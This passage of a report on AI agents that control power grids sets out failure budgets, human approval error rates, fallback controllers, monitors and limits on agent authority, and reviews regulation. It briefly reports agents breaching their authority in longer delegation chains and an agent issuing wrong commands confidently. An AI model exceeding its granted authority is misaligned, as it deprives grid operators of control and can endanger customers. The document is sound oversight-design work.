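The LOPA credit of 0.1 for answering an alarm may not apply to approving an agent's proposals. An alarm usually means that something is wrong, whereas nearly all of a good agent's proposals are right.

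*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more realistic experiments, in which 38 doctors treated simulated patients. The doctors chose drug doses, saw an AI recommendation and said whether they would stop it from taking effect. They said they would stop 83% of unsafe recommendations, or 92% including cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They had no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. A command limit would probably have blocked many of the same doses, so a company couldn't multiply the doctors' miss rate by the command limit's to get their combined miss rate.

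People without relevant training did much worse in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people to approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. All 18 decisions took them an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds each. These mistakes were much less serious than a wrong switching order, and trained operators would probably take more care.

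Wrong AI advice can also make people less accurate than they would be alone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment with a simple visual sorting task, in which people made errors in about a third of the cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong, compared with 4% for people working unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 28 pathology experts, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement about 7% of the time. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent.

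Other results are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the general public in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that 35 clinicians working under time limits made better decisions with AI recommendations than without AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. An AI adviser can therefore improve decisions overall even when its users miss many of its mistakes.

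The studies measure different things, so averaging their results would not give a valid error rate for control rooms. But they show that a company should test its own reviewers by inserting known mistakes into simulated work, rarely enough that the reviewers don't expect them.

### Making approval more effective

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Reviewers also check less when they get too many approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that 80 involved automatic approval. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

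A clearer display may not make human review more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record that an agent gives its reviewer. In a test with 12 people, reviewers found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Reviewers often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

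A more promising approach is to have operators form their own view before they see the agent's proposal. According to *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, this can reduce over-reliance, but Mastrianni and colleagues note that it can also make people reject correct advice more often. It also takes time, so it would suit a switching plan for the next day better than an emergency.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, an AI tool already used in a transmission control room. The tool offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and leaves them in full control. Comparing plans probably takes more thought than clicking "approve", but all the plans could contain the same mistake.

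### Decisions made in seconds

US transmission control centres receive new data every few seconds, while their operators make decisions minute by minute (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*). A grid that suddenly loses a large power plant can reach the threshold for load shedding in about three seconds, which is too little time for an operator to read, judge and approve an agent's proposal.

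Human review can be impractical even for agents that act less often. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each needed 20 minutes of review, the company would need 96 hours of review a day, or four people reviewing at all times. Even with enough reviewers, each review would finish 15 minutes after the next decision was due.

For fast control, people can approve the limits within which the agent acts, rather than each command, and review its record afterwards. The review may keep a mistake from being repeated, but it can't prevent the first one. A company should therefore claim no credit for human approval of commands that take effect within seconds, even if an operator is watching the screen and has a stop button.

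### Skills that operators rarely use

If the agent handles most problems, operators get less practice. Suppose a control room faces 12 overloads a year and the agent leaves 1% of them to people. The control room would then handle one by hand about every eight years, and with five shift teams, each team would do so about once in 42 years.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns of the same problem in medicine, where people meant to check an AI system may gradually become less able to do so. Bridges and Clark assume that an operator who doesn't practise a response often enough will always fail to carry it out correctly.

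Regular drills take little working time. In Bridges and Clark's example, a plant has 20 operators and 130 emergency responses. Testing every operator on every response once a year takes 2,600 ten-minute tests, or about 22 hours per operator, which is roughly 1% of working time. Nuclear plant operators, who must take such tests every year, respond correctly within ten minutes at least 90% of the time. Yet most companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

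Drills for an agent's operators should include taking over halfway through a problem, after the agent has carried out some of its actions. This is harder than handling the whole event by hand because the operator first has to work out what the agent has changed.

### Relays and automatic load shedding

If a harmful command gets past every check, protective relays still guard the equipment. They can clear a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. If an agent closes a breaker onto a damaged line, the relay should open it again almost immediately.

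Relays give little protection when an agent mistakenly opens a healthy line, because there is no short circuit to clear. They may also spread the outage by disconnecting other lines that then overload. A company should not count relays as protection against this mistake, however reliable they are. For mistakes that relays can catch, it can use its own operating and test records to decide how much protection to count. The agent also must not be able to change relay settings, since one mistake could then both cause the fault and disable the protection.

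Automatic under-frequency load shedding is the last safeguard. It acts within a fraction of a second when frequency falls below a set threshold, and it needs no central computer. But it can't correct high voltage, as the Iberian blackout showed. It may also disconnect neighbourhoods whose rooftop solar panels are supplying power to the grid, which makes the shortage worse.

How much credit the company can give load shedding depends on which harm it wants to limit. Suppose that once in 100 years a wrong command gets past the other safeguards and causes a severe shortage of power, and that load shedding prevents a collapse nine times out of ten. Load shedding then cuts regional blackouts from one in 100 years to one in 1,000. But customers still lose power once in 100 years, so the company can't give load shedding any credit towards a limit on how often the agent causes outages.

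### Fallback to a simpler controller

A grid company can also replace a faulty agent with a controller that follows fixed rules, such as holding each battery at a safe output and changing it only in response to grid frequency. A fallback controller that is already running can take over in less than a second, while people may need minutes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of air traffic controllers, who can temporarily disable some AI functions and return to manual procedures if they judge the risk to be high.

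Al-Refai and colleagues recommend defining the conditions in which an agent may operate, detecting when it leaves them and starting a safe fallback. For a grid agent, these conditions could include the number of lines out of service and the age of the latest measurements. A monitor that checks only for crashes or missing data won't detect an agent that sends wrong commands with high confidence.

The monitor often determines how much the fallback controller reduces risk. Suppose the monitor detects 80% of serious faults in time, and the fallback controller fails on 0.4% of demands. Together they fail to handle 1 − 0.8 × 0.996, or about 20%, of serious faults. A perfect fallback controller would barely change that figure, but raising detection to 95% would cut it to about 5%.

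The trigger also has to hand control to the simpler fallback controller while enough stored energy and spare line capacity remain for it to work with. If the agent has already emptied the batteries, no fallback controller can discharge them during the evening peak.

### One agent, two kinds of command

The same safeguards can be enough for one task and far too weak for another. These invented figures show the probability that each safeguard misses a harmful command, given that the earlier ones have missed it:

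| Safeguard | Switching order planned an hour ahead | Battery command every four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on commands | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Physics check with some separate data | 0.1 | 0.5, because only a quick check is possible |
| Human approval | 0.1 | 1 |
| Relays | 1 | 1 |
| All together | 0.004 | 0.2 |

If the agent issues 0.876 harmful commands of each kind a year, harmful switching orders get through about once in 285 years. Harmful battery commands get through about once in six years, more often than the target of once in 114 years. To meet the target without slowing the batteries, the company could tighten the limits until they blocked 98% of harmful commands.

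The result for switching orders depends on how many harmful proposals human reviewers are assumed to catch. If reviewers missed 40% of them, as participants in Yan's study did, the interval would fall to 71 years and switching orders would also miss the target.

### When safeguards cause harm

Every safeguard sometimes blocks a good action. The doctors in the study by Festor and colleagues stopped 29% of safe recommendations. If reviewers performed the same way with an agent that was wrong once in 100 proposals, then out of 10,000 proposals they would stop 83 of the 100 harmful ones and 2,871 of the 9,900 good ones. In practice, they would probably learn to trust such an agent and reject fewer of both.

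*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms can also lead people to stop using an automated aid. A monitor that checks an agent every four seconds makes 21,600 checks a day. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 checks, it would switch the agent off needlessly about every five days. Operators might then raise the monitor's alarm threshold or disable the monitor. Bridges and colleagues warn that unnecessary shutdowns at chemical plants add risk because accidents can happen during the restart.

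For a routine maintenance request, blocking a good action usually costs only time. In an emergency, it can cause the outage that the safeguard was meant to prevent. An approval step reduces harm only if:

wrong actions stopped × harm from each > good actions blocked or delayed too long × harm from each

Suppose an agent responds to 12 overloads a year and chooses a harmful remedy in 1% of cases. A reviewer who stops 90% of the harmful remedies prevents 0.108 of them a year. If the reviewer also blocks 5% of the good remedies or delays them too long, 0.594 overloads a year go uncorrected. Requiring approval is then worthwhile only if a harmful remedy does at least 5.5 times as much damage as an uncorrected overload.

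Approval rules could differ by action. An agent might reduce a battery's output without approval, because an operator can easily reverse that, but need approval to disconnect a town. For urgent actions, the company has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. Cancelling the action is safer when an agent error is more likely than danger to the grid, but a fixed emergency rule may be better than either cancelling the action or letting the agent proceed.

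## What current rules ask of AI in critical infrastructure

No regulator in North America or Europe appears to have set a numerical failure rate for an AI agent that controls a grid, a water system or a nuclear plant. Regulators hold the company responsible for the result and expect it to test the system, keep records and let people override the system. Many current rules were written for conventional software, and the main European duties for AI don't start until December 2027.

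### Who answers for an agent's mistakes in North America

NERC's standards bind the companies it registers for jobs such as operating transmission lines or balancing supply and demand. The standards mostly specify what a company must achieve, whatever tools it uses. If an AI agent opens the wrong line and the company doesn't bring flows back below a critical limit within 30 minutes, the company has violated the standard, just as it would have if a dispatcher had made the mistake. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The company may recover money from the vendor under their contract, but the vendor has no duties to NERC unless it is registered too.

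The company also has to show that it complied. NERC's audit worksheets suggest types of evidence but don't require any particular one, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. A company could therefore submit an agent's test results, but the auditor would have no official failure rate to compare them with.

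Another NERC standard requires anyone who fills a real-time operating position that affects reliability to hold a NERC certificate. An agent can't earn one, so a company can't put an agent in such a position. The company may still automate much of the work, as companies have done for decades with automatic generation control.

NERC's standard for remedial action schemes is the closest it has to a technical test for an AI agent. It requires the grid to survive a malfunction but doesn't set a tolerable failure rate.

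### Cyber-security and change control

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They would almost certainly cover an agent that sends switching commands, but probably not one that reviews next week's maintenance requests, even though approving two conflicting outages could leave the grid exposed for days. A mistake can therefore fall outside the rules, however large it is, if the harm takes longer than 15 minutes to arrive.

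Ampyx Cyber suggests questions that a utility should ask about AI under each of the main standards:

| Standard | Subject | Questions about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Identifying and ranking systems | Where does the agent run, and what does it connect to? |
| CIP-004 | Staff access and training | Can the agent inherit or expand a user's permissions? |
| CIP-007 | Patches, malicious code and security logs | Could staff reconstruct an incident from the agent's logged instructions and tool calls? |
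| CIP-010 | Changes to systems | Which changes to the model, its instructions or its data could alter its behaviour? |

CIP-010 is the hardest to apply. Under it, companies compare each covered system with a recorded baseline of such things as installed software and open network ports. Ampyx Cyber points out that a vendor's update to a model can change how a tool behaves without changing anything in this baseline. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, for example, the program in the control room keeps the same version number while its recommendations change. A utility could add the model version to its baseline and require the vendor to announce updates. It would then know that the agent had changed, but would still have to test whether the agent failed more often.

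In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards so that companies can use virtualisation, which lets one physical computer run several separate systems. The change gives companies more choice in how they host software, including AI, but doesn't set a minimum reliability for AI agents.

### What NERC has said about AI

NERC published non-binding advice on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in a November 2024 white paper. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, its response to the Department of Energy under an October 2023 executive order, focused mainly on how AI could help reliability.

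According to the services firm NAES, NERC has also raised the possibility of using AI to review compliance data, and of companies using it to find and report their own violations. NAES advises companies that do this to record what the tool examined, what it produced and what human review followed. Records like these would also help investigators after a switching mistake.

NERC's binding proposals in 2026 treat AI as a source of electricity demand. Walton (2026) reported in October, in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, that they would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent its proposal to federal regulators in November.

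These proposals could still set a useful precedent, because they extend reliability duties to companies that don't run the grid but can disturb it. The same reasoning would apply to a company whose agent controls home batteries, since 10,000 batteries at 5 kilowatts each would reach the 50-megawatt threshold.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a law specifically about AI, unlike the NERC standards. It classes a system as high-risk if the developer intends it as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water.

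The definition of a safety component isn't always clear. The Act's preamble describes parts that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a monitor for water pressure. An agent that watches for overloads and disconnects load would fit this description. An agent that dispatches power plants might not, because a grid can't run without dispatch. But the Act's definition, as adopted in 2024, also includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, and the failure of a dispatch agent could do so.

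For a high-risk system, the main duties relevant to failure rates are:

- The developer must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions.
- The developer must test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand.
- The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. They must also know that people tend to trust such systems too much.
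- The company that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it, and suspend it if it poses a serious risk.
- After a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must notify the authorities within two days.

The Act therefore requires developers to set numerical thresholds but doesn't specify them. One developer might accept an agent that misses one overload in 100, while another might accept no more than one in 10,000, and each could argue that its threshold was appropriate. Developers of infrastructure systems also assess their own compliance, without an outside certifier, so a disagreement about the threshold might come up only after an incident.

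These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. Those standards could still provide common test methods, or even limits for particular uses. Under the Act as adopted, a system already in service when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Regulators will have to decide whether retraining an agent's model counts as a significant design change.

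### Government advice on AI in industrial control

The most detailed official advice for plant and grid owners is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cyber-security agency, wrote with eight other security and law-enforcement bodies from seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary.

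The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They say language models typically run in business systems, while simpler predictive models are usually used closer to the machinery. A language-model agent that opens breakers would go well beyond the uses they describe.

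Every owner should also set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, though CISA doesn't suggest values. CISA wants owners to know how often a system raises false alarms and misses real problems, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. This matters because serious faults are rare. If a monitor makes 100,000 checks a year, ten of them during real faults, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms and at most ten real ones.

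An invented example in the guidance shows how easily failure rates get left out. A company wants AI to predict generator breakdowns 30 days ahead. It aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to use no more than 80% of its network bandwidth. But it requires only that false alarms be "rare" and that detection be "reliable". The one risk it lists is replacing equipment too early, although a missed breakdown could cost more. If the company set a minimum detection rate, it could reject a tool that missed half of all breakdowns but met the cost target in a lucky year.

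CISA recommends testing AI on test equipment first, then on realistic systems that aren't in service, and only then in production. It also acknowledges that stricter rules would be difficult to set because international AI standards mostly suit office computing and AI may not meet the safety standards used in industrial plants.

### Nuclear regulators

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint considerations for AI. They advised companies to consider how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be, but they did not set a permitted failure rate. The NRC, the US regulator, has also sorted possible uses of AI by autonomy, from giving people information to making decisions without them.

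A nuclear plant that installed an AI controller would still have to meet its existing safety requirements. The NRC's benchmark of less than one core damage accident in 10,000 years applies to the whole plant, so engineers would have to include the controller's failures in that total. Justifying the failure rate they used for the controller would be difficult. Britain caps reliability claims for conventional software at one failure in 10,000 demands. Designers can use the cap to work out how much protection has to come from elsewhere, but it doesn't make that failure rate acceptable.

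### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list, within 60 days, every use of AI in their operations. They must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission is worried about invented answers, configuration errors, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness", among other weaknesses.

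New York utilities will have to report their AI use twice a year and state whether each tool uses classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The utilities describe their own systems, and the commission has announced no tests of them, although some headlines called the order an audit. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the inventory will include customer chatbots and systems that use drone photographs of trees, as well as anything that affects the grid. Regulators need such a list before they can decide which systems need a limit on failures.

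### SAFERai.power

Utilities and their suppliers are trying to make general rules like these usable in a control room. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* is meant to add evidence from the power sector to existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and the CIP standards. It covers AI throughout a utility, from customer service to restoring power after a storm.

EPRI's central document is a risk file for each important use of AI. The file records the system's purpose, data, known limitations, human oversight, test results and incidents, and which changes would require a new assessment. EPRI wants separate evidence from the vendor and the utility, because a sound product can be unsafe in a particular control room. For example, a vendor might show that an agent rarely chooses a wrong switching order, but the utility might have given the agent access to breakers the vendor never tested it on.

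The first six months of the programme cover the file format and risk classes, and the next six cover test protocols and pilots. EPRI plans to publish version 1.0 in months 13 to 18, with templates for safety and reliability cases, and the full open-source toolkit in 2028. Founding members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year for two years and each contribute about 80 hours of expert time. They include AI vendors as well as utilities, so some members will help design the assessments later used on their own products. EPRI says that members who pay more don't get more influence over the framework.

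EPRI's plan includes no failure limits. A finished risk file could include a limit and the evidence for it, but the utility would have to choose that limit.

### COGNITO

Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO* helps a utility decide whether it is ready to use AI. In five steps, the utility identifies an operational problem, matches it to a type of AI, checks its readiness, plans the project and chooses safeguards. In *Cognito Framework Workbook*, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026) sort uses of AI into four levels by the consequences of failure, and separately by how mature the technology is.

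The tool gives each project a risk score from 1 to 45, based on nine kinds of consequence such as safety, continuity of service and damage to equipment. The score helps utilities rank projects, but a score of 30 does not correspond to any number of failures per year. The laboratory recommends stronger safeguards for higher consequences but avoids a mandatory checklist, so two utilities whose projects have the same score could install different protection.

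COGNITO includes questions about whether the utility has measured its present performance and set thresholds for going ahead. A utility could use these questions to compare an agent with its current control room. But Jones and colleagues treat AI as an assistant to human judgement, so a utility that wanted an agent to act alone would need evidence beyond what the workbook is mainly designed to collect.

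### Numerical limits or process duties?

Supporters of numerical limits can cite safety integrity levels and Al-Refai and colleagues, who include failure rates in their definition of a reliable agent. The practical argument for limits is that a company can carry out every required procedure and still have an unsafe agent. Suppose two utilities test their agents, keep logs and set a fallback threshold, as CISA recommends. One returns to manual control if its agent mishandles more than 1% of overloads, and the other if its agent mishandles more than 0.01%. Both have followed CISA's advice, but the first tolerates a failure rate 100 times as high.

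Numerical limits also help regulators notice when standards slip. If a utility loosens its limit from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 500, the change is easy to see. A revised oversight policy is much harder to compare with the old one.

The FAA has long relied on process requirements for software, and CISA, EPRI and Idaho National Laboratory have taken a similar approach to AI. The case for this approach is strongest when failures are too rare to measure by testing. Nobody can show by testing that an agent causes fewer than one disaster per billion hours, so a regulator that demanded this would either ban the agent or receive a calculation based on guesses. Process requirements can also catch problems that a failure count would miss, such as an agent with access to equipment it doesn't need. And a numerical limit can encourage companies to test on easy cases or stop improving once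 they pass.

Probability limits and process duties are compatible, and aviation already uses both, with probability limits for hardware. Fast simulation can test many grid agents against a limit of one failure in 100 or even 10,000 demands, so the common objection that software reliability can't be measured is much weaker at those rates. Regulators could set limits in that range now and rely on process duties and caps on an agent's authority for rarer and more serious failures.

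They would first need data. New York could ask utilities to add three items to their twice-yearly reports for each agent: how many times it needed to act, how many times it failed, and which version was running. If 20 utilities used the same version in similar conditions and each reported 150 occasions without a failure, the combined 3,000 occasions would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000. A single utility's 150 occasions could only show that the rate was below about one in 50.

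## A worked specification for an autonomous grid controller

Suppose a grid company wants an AI agent to dispatch 500 megawatts of batteries. The agent chooses new charging and discharging levels every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. An automatic check simulates each command before it takes effect, and operators can cancel a command once it has started. The company can set a limit for the agent by starting from how often the agent may cut off customers and working back to how often its decisions may be wrong.

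Every value below is an assumption, though some have a precedent.

| Quantity | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted shortfalls from all causes | 0.1 a year | Usual North American adequacy limit |
| Agent's share of them | 1% | Precedents in aviation and nuclear power |
| Harmful commands the check misses | 1% | None |
| Remaining harmful commands that operators miss | 10% | Usual credit for answering an alarm within 20 minutes |
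| Sudden change in power the grid can withstand | 2,000 megawatts | Illustration |
| Largest power plant | 1,000 megawatts | Illustration |
| Energy in the full batteries | 2,000 megawatt-hours | Four hours at full output |

A command counts as harmful if it would lead to load shedding unless something stopped it. Emptying the batteries before an evening peak when supply is tight would count, but charging at a slightly wrong time usually just costs money.

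### Step 1: the agent's share

The agent's failure budget is its share of the permitted shortfalls:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 load-shedding events a year, or one in 1,000 years

British aviation regulators also used shares of 1% when they divided their limit for aircraft systems equally among 100 assumed failure conditions. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the nuclear regulator may accept a permanent change to a reactor that adds between one in a million and one in 100,000 to the yearly frequency of core damage, but not more. That range is 1% to 10% of the regulator's benchmark of one in 10,000, so a share of 1% is at the strict end.

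There are still good reasons to question the share. Aviation's count of 100 was chosen for convenience, and a grid company that hasn't listed its other sources of failure can't know whether all the shares add up to 100%. Planners may also have allotted the whole 0.1 to generation shortages, in which case the agent's events would push the total above it. And the adequacy limit was never meant to cover control errors, so applying it to them is a convention.

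The company should at least apply the 1% allowance to all its AI agents combined. Otherwise it could multiply the allowance by ten by splitting one agent into ten.

### Step 2: independent safeguards

If the check and the operators fail independently, the agent may issue this many harmful commands:

0.001 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1) = 1 a year, or about 1 in 105,000 decisions

By the rule of three, the company needs about 315,000 decisions without a harmful one to show this with 95% confidence, which takes three years at one site.

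The 10% figure for operators depends on them having enough time to notice a bad command after it begins. Limiting changes in battery output to 50 megawatts a minute would give them 20 minutes before the batteries went from full discharge to full charge.

### Step 3: a mistake the check shares

The check may use the same grid records as the agent. Assume now that it misses 10% of harmful commands for the same reason the agent issued them, and 1% of the others. With s for the shared misses and c for the ordinary ones:

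share the check misses = s + (1 − s) × c = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

With B for the failure budget and h for the share operators miss:

tolerable harmful commands per year = B ÷ (h × (s + (1 − s) × c)) = 0.001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.109) = 0.092

years of evidence = 3 ÷ 0.092 = 33

The agent may now issue at most one harmful command in about 11 years, or 1 in 1.15 million decisions. The check now stops 89% of harmful commands instead of 99%, so the share it misses has risen from 1% to 11%, and showing that the agent meets its limit takes 11 times as much evidence.

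Simulations suggest that 10% is a reasonable guess and could be too low. Xia tested a check on a local network with 26 solar sites, using requests to raise solar output that were deliberately close to the voltage limit. With correct records, the check approved 3% of the unsafe requests. It approved 42% when the records listed a solar unit on the wrong phase of the three-phase network, 24% when they understated a line's impedance, and 12% when an inverter setting was wrong. If the records had a phase error for one unsafe request in five and were correct for the rest, the check would approve about 11% of them.

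*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested another check on a small model grid. The check stopped all 421 unsafe commands when its model of the grid was exact. It let through 5.6% of unsafe commands when the real loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, and 30% when the lines could carry 20% less than in the model.

Separate measurements reduce the shared misses but don't eliminate them. Xia added readings from customers' smart meters and a small trial step before each full action. The check then approved 12% of unsafe requests under phase errors, down from 42%, but it rejected 22% of safe requests when the records were correct, up from 3%. A grid company could accept that rejection rate for routine battery dispatch, where a rejected command usually means the batteries stay at their previous level for another five minutes.

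### Which assumptions matter most

Each row changes one assumption from step 3, which needs 33 years of evidence.

| Assumption | Easier value | Years of evidence | Harder value | Years of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's share of permitted shortfalls | 10% | 3.3 | 0.1% | 327 |
| Check's ordinary misses | 0.1% | 30 | 5% | 44 |
| Misses the check shares with the agent | 1% | 6 | 30% | 92 |
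| Operators' misses | 1% | 3.3 | 40% | 131 |
| Operators always make the shared mistake too | No | 33 | Yes | 303 |

Cutting the shared misses from 10% to 1% saves 27 years of testing, while making the check ten times better at catching ordinary errors saves less than three. A company with money for only one improvement should probably spend it on separate measurements.

The last row is the most worrying. When operators see the same wrong data as the agent and the check, the tolerable rate falls to one harmful command a century.

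Even without that problem, the operators' miss rate is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's tendency to follow wrong automated advice seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable they are. Published rates can also understate the problem. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathology experts is 38 cases out of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher as a share of the wrong advice alone. A company can check its own operators with a fairly small test, since catching 30 planted mistakes in a row would support a miss rate of at most 10%.

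The agent's share is purely a choice, yet it affects the result as much as any safeguard. A company that failed to collect 33 years of evidence could raise the share to 10% and need only 3.3 years. Regulators should therefore fix the share before testing starts.

No version of an agent will run for 33 years, so the company could pool one year of operation from each of 33 similar sites, or simulate 3.4 million decisions. If each computer simulated one decision a minute, 100 computers would finish in 24 days. Weather, demand and data change little between consecutive five-minute decisions, so the simulation should draw decisions from many different days instead of replaying a few days in full.

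### Step 4: limits on severity and authority

The budget of 0.001 events a year also needs severity classes. The class boundaries below are assumptions too. The classes follow a frequency-severity line with a slope of 1.5, so an outage ten times as large must be about 32 times rarer.

| Class | Effect | Limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | A harmful command, stopped before customers lose power | 0.092 a year | Simulation and operating records |
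| Local | Up to 100 megawatt-hours unserved | 0.001 a year, including larger outages | The rate above and tests of the safeguards |
| Serious | 100 to 1,000 megawatt-hours unserved | 0.00003 a year | Simulated size of the outages |
| Regional | Over 1,000 megawatt-hours, or any uncontrolled cascade | No single agent failure may cause it | Limits on authority |

The company can't directly measure a rate of one serious outage in 32,000 years. But if the agent causes at most 0.001 outages a year, it meets the limit for serious ones as long as no more than about 3% of its outages exceed 100 megawatt-hours. Simulating 100 varied outages and finding none that large would support the 3% figure.

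The regional class has no numerical failure rate because no test could support one. The Concorde standard likewise set no permitted probability for individual catastrophic failures, according to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*.

To keep one failure from causing a regional blackout, the company has to limit what the agent can do:

- **Power.** The agent controls at most 500 megawatts of batteries, which can swing by 1,000 megawatts. Together with the loss of the largest plant, that is the 2,000 megawatts the grid can withstand.
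- **Speed.** Equipment at the batteries holds the agent's changes to 50 megawatts a minute. Local controls that respond to frequency are exempt.
- **Energy.** Before the evening peak, the batteries refuse any command that would take them below 60% of full charge. A limit on power alone would let the agent drain all 2,000 megawatt-hours over an afternoon. With the reserve, a bad afternoon costs at most 800.
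- **Delegation.** The agent may not pass its commands through other agents. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more breaches of authority in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more tasks.

Holding the energy reserve costs money, because that power can't be sold earlier in the day. The company might relax the reserve requirement in mild seasons, when losing the batteries would not lead to load shedding.

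All agents built on the same base model count as one agent toward the 500-megawatt limit, whichever companies run them. Existing thresholds tend to count by company. The UK government's *Large load controllers* describes planned cyber-security duties for companies that control 300 megawatts or more. Four companies with 250 megawatts each would stay below that threshold even if one model ran all four fleets.

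The batteries also need a fallback controller with fixed rules. If the agent stops, or holds back charge that the grid needs at the peak, the fallback controller follows a discharge schedule that operators approved the day before. Stewart and colleagues recommend an off-switch, a safe mode and separate "watchdog" programs that monitor the agent's input data and processing time. They advise against giving one agent sole responsibility for any critical function. They would also switch to safe mode when the model reports low confidence, but models' confidence has predicted their mistakes poorly in tests, so this can only be an extra trigger.

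### Step 5: operating rules

At 0.001 load-shedding events a year, outages are too rare to show the company that the agent has become worse. It has to count near misses, meaning harmful commands that a safeguard stopped or that did no damage because the grid happened to have power to spare. The second kind may go unnoticed at the time, but the company can find many of them by rerunning each day's commands overnight with corrected data.

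If the agent were exactly at its limit of 0.092 harmful commands a year, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 9%, and the chance of two or more would be 0.4%. Two harmful commands in 12 months are therefore strong evidence that the agent is over its limit, though one could be bad luck.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets triggers of this kind for reactors, based on the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or about a year's running. According to the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, more than three can bring extra oversight, more than six require action, and more than 25 are unacceptable. The NRC chose the first threshold so that about 95% of plants would normally stay within it. It used risk models to set the other two at the shutdown rates that would raise the yearly frequency of core damage by one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

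A grid company can use the agent's own shadow-mode record as the basis for comparison, since it has no population of similar agents. The numbers in these triggers are again assumptions.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| More rejected commands in a week than in 95% of weeks in shadow mode | Engineers review the rejections while the agent keeps running |
| One harmful command | The agent may control only 250 megawatts until engineers find and correct the cause |
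| Operators catch fewer than 90% of planted mistakes | The agent may control only 250 megawatts until they pass a new test |
| Two harmful commands in 12 months, or any load shedding the agent caused | The fallback controller takes over until the company approves the agent again |
| Operators catch fewer than 70% of planted mistakes | The fallback controller takes over until they pass a new test |
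| Old data, or separate meters that contradict the main data | The fallback controller takes over immediately |

The 90% and 70% thresholds come from the NRC's thresholds for emergency drills at nuclear plants. The first trigger will go off during two or three weeks each year even if nothing has changed, so it leads only to a review.

*Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends a similar sequence, in which a breach narrows the permitted actions, repeated breaches trigger a conservative policy, and persistently high risk requires human authorisation. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an AI agent used as a monitor has the same reliability problems as the agent it watches. The program that applies these triggers should therefore use fixed rules.

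*The CASE Framework* (2026), written for business software, goes further by giving an agent more autonomy while it has error budget left and more human review as it uses the budget up. This works when errors are frequent and minor. A grid agent with 0.001 permitted events a year will almost always have its whole budget left. A year without an outage is very little evidence that it deserves more authority, so the company should grant it only after new tests.

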